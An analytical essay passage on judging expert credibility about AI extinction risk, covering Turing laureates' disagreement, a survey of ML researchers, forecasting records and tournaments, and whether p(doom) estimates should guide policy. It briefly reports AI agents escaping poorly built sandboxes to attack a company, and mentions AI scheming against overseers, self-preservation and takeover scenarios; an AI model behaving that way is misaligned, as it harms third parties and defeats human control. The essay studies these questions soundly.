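Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize. He and Bengio think AI could endanger civilisation. In a 2024 article in *Science*, they and 23 colleagues warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems.

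LeCun thinks this is nonsense, and by October 2026 he was saying so bluntly. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he also called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments used to run software that might do damage. El Destape's *Está delirando* summarises his argument that the agents did what their designers had built them to do and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. He worries more that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

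He gave more of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him calling an AI takeover science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that with proper safety standards, developing it would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that because AI improves gradually and in many areas, no superpowered system will suddenly appear and rule over people.

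LeCun's explanation of the July incident, that somebody built the sandbox badly, could be entirely correct. A security engineer will want to know who left the hole, but a safety researcher will also want to know why the agents went through it and attacked a company. His claim that progress will stay gradual is a forecast, and the Turing Award doesn't recognize skill at forecasting. Hinton, another winner, has a mixed forecasting record. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since he founded AMI Labs and argues that robots need an entirely new kind of AI, though he may well have founded the company because he already believed this.

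A small calculation shows what a listener can get from the laureates' names alone. The numbers are invented. Suppose she gives some claim about AI catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and treats a laureate's endorsement as making the claim three times as credible, which means tripling the odds. Hinton endorses the claim, and then LeCun, equally qualified, denies it:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3} \;\;(25\%) \qquad\text{then}\qquad \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{9} \;\;(10\%)$$

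Her estimate is back where it started. Bengio's endorsement would raise it to 25% again if he had reached his view independently of Hinton. But the two have long worked on the same methods and they sign the same warnings, so his agreement should count for less. If it multiplies her odds by only 1.5, her estimate rises to about 14%.

She should also reconsider tripling the odds, which makes sense if a laureate gets this sort of question right three times out of four. If each of three laureates independently gives the right answer with probability *q*, the chance that they don't all agree is 3*q*(1 − *q*). That is 56% when *q* is 0.75 but only 14% when *q* is 0.95, so the split is some evidence that Turing Award winners are not near-infallible on AI risk. Three people are a tiny sample, but their disagreement is enough to show that "ask a Turing Award winner" isn't a usable rule.

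The disagreement shows that people who understand the technology can believe in the danger or doubt it, so it is wrong to dismiss either view, as people often do, as ignorance of the technology. The three laureates disagree about whether future systems will pursue goals of their own, how abruptly they will improve, and whether engineers will fix the flaws in time, and none of them won his prize for answering those questions.

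### Who is trespassing?

Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) opens with the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran trials, found no such effect and dismissed him as a crank. Ballantyne's trespassers are experts like Pauling who pass judgement in another field, where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. They are harder to spot than ordinary cranks because their expertise is real, and being right so often in their own field makes them confident in others.

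Many trespassers have some relevant expertise. Ballantyne describes "hybridized questions", which need the evidence and skills of more than one field. An expert in one of those fields can contribute to the answer, but trespasses by giving it alone. AI risk is a hybridized question, because no one works in all the fields that a p(doom) estimate draws on.

Ballantyne considers several excuses a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has no relevant evidence. Machine learning researchers who regard the safety literature as speculation say this, and so do safety writers who think we can learn nothing about superintelligence from experience with today's models. Another is that the trespasser's own field has already settled the matter. A third is that his skills carry over to the other field. Pauling could have used this excuse, which is the most tempting one for clever people.

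Both sides make claims outside their expertise, but in different fields, so it helps to look at the particular claim. A safety writer with no technical training who says that current training methods cannot produce a safe system is making a claim about machine learning. A machine learning professor who says that an AI would want to survive only if someone programmed it to is denying a well-known argument in the safety literature, that almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being switched off. He may be right, but if he has never read that argument, he is speaking outside his expertise, as Pauling did. Neither of them has the standing to expect others to adopt their p(doom).

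### What AI researchers know about the safety literature

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out how many machine learning researchers have read the AI safety literature. He emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 replies (about 10%). He counted anyone with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience as an expert, which is a fairly low bar. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

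Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety terms were much less familiar.

| Safety term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
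| Instrumental convergence | different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | having AI pursue what humanity would want if wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The abstract of Field's study understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard of the term but knew nothing more.

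Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought these risks were generally overstated, and it is consistent to believe both. About a third thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Opinions tended to cluster, and Field describes one group that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent.

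People who knew the safety terms better were more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% (about four people) thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

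His data cannot show this, because concern about the danger may have led people to read about it. The terms are also the vocabulary of a particular community, so knowing them may mostly show that someone has spent time among its members. A survey would probably find that people who can name all the tarot cards have more faith in tarot than people who can't, but that would not be a reason for sceptics to study the cards.

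Another problem is that the sample included few safety researchers. They made up nine per cent of 111 people, or about ten, and most came through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study and to which Field himself belonged. The true number may be smaller. The published shares for the occupational groups exactly fit a total of 86 people, which would mean eight safety researchers, and the safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered.

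Seven people who know all the terms and are all worried can create much of a correlation by themselves. Let *p* be their share of the sample, Δ the gap between their average and everybody else's, and σ the overall spread, with *x* standing for familiarity and *y* for agreement that the risks are overstated. The survey's figures give a *p* of 0.081, a Δ*y* of about −1.7 and a σ*y* of 1.19. Assume, for illustration, that the safety researchers were two points more familiar with instrumental convergence on the five-point scale, and that the overall spread in familiarity was 1.3 points. If familiarity made no difference at all within either group, the correlation would still be

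$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_x\,\Delta_y}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y} = \frac{0.081 \times 0.919 \times 2 \times (-1.7)}{1.3 \times 1.19} \approx -0.16$$

That is more than two-thirds of the correlation that Field reports, and it comes only from including a few people who chose safety research as a career.

The only part of the survey that could detect a causal effect was an experiment on whether reading changes minds. Field randomly assigned respondents to read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. The warnings had no statistically significant effect compared with the article. This doesn't show that learning has no effect, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from a term of study.

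Even allowing for its low response rate, the survey suggests that many people with a respectable record in machine learning know little about the arguments they are asked to judge on television. The safety researchers had a smaller gap in their knowledge, since they were less familiar than their colleagues with the harder machine learning terms, such as Markov random fields. Both findings are what one would expect if each group were working slightly outside its expertise.

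### When a field awards its own credentials

If a machine learning degree is weak evidence of expertise in safety, an outsider might look instead at the credentials that safety researchers give one another. The best known is probably a place on MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reported in December 2025 that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years and that MATS had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Its scholars have therefore beaten a lot of competition. But the judges come largely from the same community, as with the AI Alignment Forum, so an outsider can't tell from admission whether that community's idea of good work is sound.

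Some researchers who study language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, don't engage with mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its overseers, to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the scheming papers. These critics want stricter evidence because they take scheming seriously.

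Transformer returned to the subject in April 2026, writing that the field is "mostly talking to itself", this time meaning that it neglects the public. The commentator Anton Leicht took almost the opposite view. He thinks high expert credibility is one of the movement's strongest assets and fears that a badly run popular campaign would ruin it. Both complaints could be fair, because a field can neglect the public and also submit its work to too few sceptical outsiders. The credibility Leicht values depends on scrutiny by those outsiders.

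Some readers who replied under the first article in Transformer thought the criticism unfair or "a few years out of date". One wrote that most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing work that academics find uninteresting. The same reader pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had held a conference for traditional academics and offered £15 million in grants, enough for only half the projects it wanted to support. Another said that training groups now advertise on LinkedIn to find people from outside the community, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. But someone who runs an AI safety programme was more sympathetic to the article, writing that the community has a start-up mindset and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

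The comparison with academia is somewhat persuasive, since the rest of machine learning relies on preprints too. Researchers had been citing and extending DeepSeek's R1 model paper for months before *Nature* published a reviewed version in September 2025. The claim about MATS scholars matters more because outsiders could check it by counting papers, though the reader who made it gave no figures. If it is right, the field's newer members are acquiring a credential that outsiders can recognise, but it is a credential for research skill. A reviewer who accepts a paper on detecting deception in a language model has checked whether the experiment supports the paper's conclusions, and has no reason to consider the author's estimate of the risk from AI.

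In 2023, David Krueger listed excuses he had heard from safety researchers for not publishing in the usual venues. Some said they were too busy, which is understandable if they expect superintelligence within a few years. But some also told him, "We don't know how to write ML papers," so in their case the absence of papers did reflect a missing skill.

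## What does a forecasting record show?

Outsiders who learn little from a speaker's degrees can look at the speaker's track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence of expertise. Several of the best-known commentators on AI risk owe part of their reputation to forecasts that came true, and their critics keep lists of the ones that didn't. Few of those lists are complete, and many of the forecasts on them are too vague to be judged right or wrong.

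### How to score a forecast

People can score the answer to a forecasting question only if the wording specifies what counts as success and by when. Forecasters call such a question resolvable. Two entries in *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades named people's predictions for that year, illustrate the difference. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" within a year. The grader marked this mostly false, but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that a company called HOC would have AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in proof-checking software as competently as he could. The grader marked this prediction false without qualification.

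Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. But calibration is not much of an achievement by itself, since someone who gives 50% to every coin toss is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. If *p* is the probability, *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and there are *N* forecasts, the score is

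$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives each of ten events an 80% chance scores 0.16 if eight of them happen.

Comparing two people's Brier scores is fair only if they answered the same questions or equally hard ones, because someone can get an excellent score by predicting only near-certain events.

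### A disagreement about a mathematics contest

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who used to lead language model alignment at OpenAI, have argued for years about how suddenly AI will become powerful. In November 2021 they looked for something they could check, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He put Yudkowsky's figure at over 16%, and after emailing him treated it as exactly 16%.

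The gold medal came at the last opportunity. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's account of testing an experimental model on that year's problems. The model had two 4.5-hour sessions, as the human contestants did, with no tools or internet, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language.

If Christiano's figure is taken as 8%, the Brier scores for this one question are

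$$\text{Christiano: } (0.08 - 1)^2 = 0.846 \qquad \text{Yudkowsky: } (0.16 - 1)^2 = 0.706$$

Yudkowsky did better, but both scores are poor. A person who knew nothing about AI or mathematics and said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than either of theirs. Both men thought the gold medal unlikely, though Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that the other did.

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did (0.16 against 0.08), so by Bayes' rule a listener who had trusted them equally on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour. Christiano had said in advance that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of "epistemic credit" (a doubling of the odds) if an AI won, and that he himself would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

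Even two to one may be too much. One reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, which would make Yudkowsky's forecast fairly cautious. People also disagreed about the bet's terms. According to comments preserved with the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had at one point referred to the capability existing by the end of 2025. When OpenAI announced its result, one reader thought it satisfied the looser wording, and another thought it fell just short of the bet's standards but was nearly a win for Yudkowsky.

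Christiano's result was mixed, because he had also given under a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest of the six problems. OpenAI's model solved the other five but missed that one, so he was right on the question where he was more confident.

The two men's difficulty in finding a bet is as informative as the bet's result. They disagree enormously about humanity's chances of survival, but when they looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, they found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days". Christiano offered a bet on economic growth, in which he gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

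### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and resigned, has perhaps the most admired forecasting record in the field. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) forecast the next five years of AI as a story. He said that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, but he tried to write his in chronological order, as events unfold in reality.

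Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right," then lists some things he got wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had expected this in mid-2024. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than in his story, and the wave of AI-written propaganda he had predicted did not arrive. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is a sympathetic judge, since he had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo and was introducing it to readers.

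*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* is a more careful, claim-by-claim assessment of the essay. It found the predictions "generally very impressive" and the overall pace about right, with accuracy falling in the later years. The grader admits that the scoring was subjective, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote the new scenario with Kokotajlo. One of the claims the grader most admired was that by 2023 revenue would repay the cost of training a model "within a year or so". In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo evaluated his own essay. These assessments have some value, but outsiders should want one from somebody motivated to find mistakes.

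The essay is a story, and most of it carries no probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that people who stay vague are more likely to be right, but that a detailed hypothesis can be worth working out even if it's unlikely. If a story has twelve independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the whole story has about a 7% chance of coming true, so a few misses don't discredit it. But a generous reader can also find hits in almost any story with enough parts, so it matters who decides what counts as a hit.

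The new scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and ends with AI agents capable of taking control from humanity. It contained many more numbers, and its authors graded themselves on them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable items at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario predicted would take two years would take about three. The authors deserve credit for publishing this grade, particularly less than a year after the scenario made them famous.

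The 65% depends heavily on what the forecasters at AI Futures Project averaged. One item was how much AI speeds up programmers' work. They now think their estimate for early 2025 was too high, because they made it before the research group METR published a study in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that this item scored only 17% mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level, and much less because of the speed of change since. The forecaster added that a score of 80% for the companies' finances averaged valuations with revenue, and that revenue alone was ahead of the forecast. Critics and admirers of the scenario could therefore each quote a true figure to support their view.

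### Yudkowsky's early predictions

In 2022, after Yudkowsky had written that humanity was almost certain to die soon, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published a post arguing that people gave Yudkowsky's risk estimates too much weight, and that they deserved no more than those of other established alignment researchers. Garfinkel conceded that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. But he thought that at each stage of his career Yudkowsky had made a dramatic prediction about technology that later proved wrong, or at least looked overconfident. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade or so.

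The replies persuaded Garfinkel to make several corrections. He wrote that he should have either defended the conclusion about deference properly or dropped it, because he had never really weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's obvious contributions. He explained that the examples he had called "cherry-picked" in the original post were the first that came to mind after he had formed an impression of Yudkowsky's record from old mailing lists and papers. He also said he might remove one example because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of it. He stood by the claim that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He answered the objection that anyone's teenage essays would look silly now by saying that few teenagers go on to found an organisation around such a belief, and that the old prediction closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was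 making in 2022.

One researcher replied that the people with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim, often because they had not had the ideas early enough to make one. On this view, anyone who works in a new field will have a mixed record, and a listener should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, even while discounting his exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker can still be a poor source of probabilities. He is right, and it matters a good deal whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. But the researcher did point out a real weakness in lists of old mistakes, since people who make no big claims do very well on them.

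### Hits that people remember

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, meant only reading images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In 2023, when he began to warn the public about AI, he said that until recently he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. By his own account, he ex­pected progress too soon in radiology and too late in AI more generally. Sceptics tend to cite his radiology forecast, while admirers tend to cite his change of mind about smarter-than-human AI.

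In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for deep learning, published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT came out that November, and people have teased him about the essay ever since. He maintains that the problems he described, such as unreliable reasoning and invented facts, have persisted. The dispute can continue indefinitely because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as hitting a wall.

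His method was much better later that spring, when he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. They included reliably answering questions about a novel's plot and characters, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Words such as "reliably" leave some room for argument, but these claims could be proved wrong. A prediction that AI will not do something by 2029 can fail as soon as AI does it but can't be confirmed until the deadline, so an early count will tend to make sceptics look less accurate than they are.

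A fund's returns are weak evidence about its manager's forecasts, because they also depend on what other investors already expected, how much the fund borrowed and when it bought. An investor could be right about AI and still lose money by paying too much for shares in chip makers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027, and then started an investment fund based on his views. Admirers who cited the fund's large gains as vindication had no good way to dismiss the losses it made in July 2026, though neither result is strong evidence about whether his forecasts were right.

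Luck and selection affect all these records. If 1,000 commentators each predicted ten coin tosses, about one of them would get all ten right, and that person would get the most attention. Hardly anyone now reads the other essays from 2021 that predicted what 2026 would be like.

Someone who always expects fast progress, or always expects slow progress, will also look wise for as long as events go that way. Forecasters' errors about AI have changed direction several times. In 2022, forecasters expected too little progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had overestimated that year's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. Predictions for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence were likewise a little too high for benchmark scores, but far too low for revenue. The blog's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January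 forecast of how long a software task AI could handle already looked clearly too conservative by early March. The blog's writer registers predictions in advance and publicly marks the failures, which is rare and is a better reason for trust than any single correct prediction.

### What forecasting tournaments have found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known research on expert prediction. Over about twenty years he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on politics and economics. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than lesser-known ones. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. This should concern anyone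 who relies on a single theory of how AI will turn out, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified amateurs who kept making accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years, and called them superforecasters. A popular claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That comparison is weak evidence of how they would do against specialists in their own fields. Analysts tend to know one region or subject, and the questions covered many, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have had to forecast the price of the rouble.

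The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and specialists together from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and offered prizes for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI, with a median for extinction caused by AI of about 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

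Months of argument barely changed participants' views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, remark that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing evidence about a distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe when nobody is likely to embarrass them by checking. The paper, which Tetlock co-wrote, warns that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

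The specialists also had closer ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The forecasts may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In their separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction a probability about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect specialists and superforecasters less, because they had firmer views or more practice, but nobody has measured by how much.

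By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
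| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The IMO result counted against Christiano in the earlier bet, but he had given it more than three times the probability that the superforecasters did.

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists expected more of their own field's technology than superforecasters did, and in climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. A general tendency to expect a lot from one's own field would explain both the specialists' success on AI and their larger error on hydrogen.

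Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in either group did no better than assuming no change or extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped considerably but still did not beat extending the trend.

The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks and found no clear tendency for more accurate forecasters to give higher or lower estimates. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

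The optimists did better on a different measure. Participants who best predicted the other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, and Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were. But someone can predict other forecasters' views well without knowing much about AI.

The superforecasters' errors about benchmarks are plausibly linked to their low estimate of extinction. In a separate survey, they were asked to suppose that AGI or something equally transformative arrives by 2070, and they put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1%, more than four times their answer without that assumption. Their low estimate therefore came partly from doubting that AI would advance quickly, the subject on which their record is worst. An outsider could reasonably adjust their 0.38% upwards for this, but not as far as 3%, because the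 superforecasters also disagreed with the specialists about what powerful AI would do once it existed, and none of the resolved questions tested that.

### Ten years without extinction

Waiting for results will not settle the disagreement either. Take the two medians, 0.38% and 3%, and spread each evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Over ten years the superforecasters' view gives extinction a chance of about 0.05%, and the specialists' view gives it about 0.38%. If ten years pass and everybody is still alive, the odds between the two views shift by a factor of

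$$\frac{1 - 0.0038 \times \tfrac{10}{78}}{1 - 0.03 \times \tfrac{10}{78}} = \frac{0.99951}{0.99615} \approx 1.0034$$

That is about a third of one percent. A listener who initially thought the two views equally likely would move from 50% to 50.08% in favour of the superforecasters. Even if humanity reaches 2100 safely, the odds in the superforecasters' favour would be multiplied by only 0.9962 divided by 0.97, or about 1.03.

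A sceptic who points out that the doomsayers have been wrong every year so far has a very weak argument against anyone who puts the risk of extinction at a few percent a century. The argument is much stronger against people who gave a high probability to extinction by a particular date. Someone who in 2020 put extinction by 2025 at 90% gave survival a 10% chance, about a tenth of the probability a sceptic would have given it.

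The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from questions that resolve sooner and on which worried and unworried people make different predictions. There are not many of these. In the tournament, the forecasters most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed most about extinction. If both sides make the same predictions for the next five years, the results cannot show which side is right about the following fifty. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some on AI's economic effects, and they may show which side is more accurate better than the first batch did.

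### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate the risk of losing control of a superintelligent machine is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing that has happened before is much like it. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how frequent large ones should be and physics gives the damage. No comparable theory of AI exists. The last way is to offer a personal judgement and ask for trust on the strength of one's record. But a brilliant record of predicting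 elections would not convince anyone that aliens were about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that ordinary scoring can't catch people who exaggerate small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster had the better Brier score, and conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration in practice.

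The figure of a trillion depends on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so that luck in which events they draw outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough. Only about 800 of those would concern events rarer than 1 in 100, so a test made up entirely of such events could be shorter. In any field with several hundred comparable questions, such as aircraft faults, a forecasting record can therefore reveal who exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction, but for the simpler reason that there are no comparable questions.

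They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. In addition, one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is wise to report the high end of her range. Their main objection is political. They argue that a government owes people reasons for restricting what they may do, and that a made-up number is not a reason. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development.

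Some people who take the danger seriously accept part of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that no standard method for calculating p(doom) exists. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls the task "daunting" and reports that in March 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an average of 5% to extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about three percentage points of it from AI. That is close to the specialists' median in the tournament, but the agreement is weak support because Metaculus forecasters can read the tournament's results.

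Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus and used to work for the institute that ran the tournament, replied directly in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024), arguing that everybody who talks about the future is using probabilities, whether or not they write them down. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call a risk "negligible", a word that readers will interpret in very different ways. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes the same case at length. A trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy are both "very unlikely", but it is useful to be able to say how much less likely one is than the other. On this view, giving a number implies no more knowledge than using the vague phrase it replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle, and object only to using such numbers in policy.

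Numerical forecasts let readers check whether a person's estimates are consistent, as one of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. She imagines a person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Readers could not have caught the error if Hickman had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

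Her evidence that forecasts help in unusual situations comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is impressive, but wars are common and this question was settled within weeks, so it is a much stronger reason to listen to forecasters about the next war than about the end of humanity.

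The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader's comment. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asked, how can they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? That claim is also a forecast about extinction, and it has no reference class, theory or track record behind it. Their partial answer is that whoever wants to limit people's freedom carries the burden of proof. But this is a political principle, and it does not establish how large the risk is. Someone who thinks companies need people's consent before endangering them would put the burden on the companies.

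Their argument does establish that nobody's forecasting record is reason enough to believe their p(doom), whether it is 0.01% or 50%. A government can still treat the number as a summary of somebody's reasoning and ask to hear that reasoning. It should also ask what assumptions the number rests on. Some people count only extinction as doom, and others include a permanent loss of control. Another reader of the essay noticed that an estimate may or may not allow for efforts to prevent the disaster. A speaker who says 10% because she expects governments to act is much more alarmed than one who says 10% expecting them to do nothing.

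Listeners also disagree about what counts as a high p(doom). Lina Khan, who then headed the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their p(doom) were about a thousand times lower than that.

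## Does having worked at an AI company make a warning more credible?

People who work at AI companies see systems and hear conversations that outsiders don't, so their warnings attract attention even when they have no famous prize or forecasting record. The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had not worked on safety.

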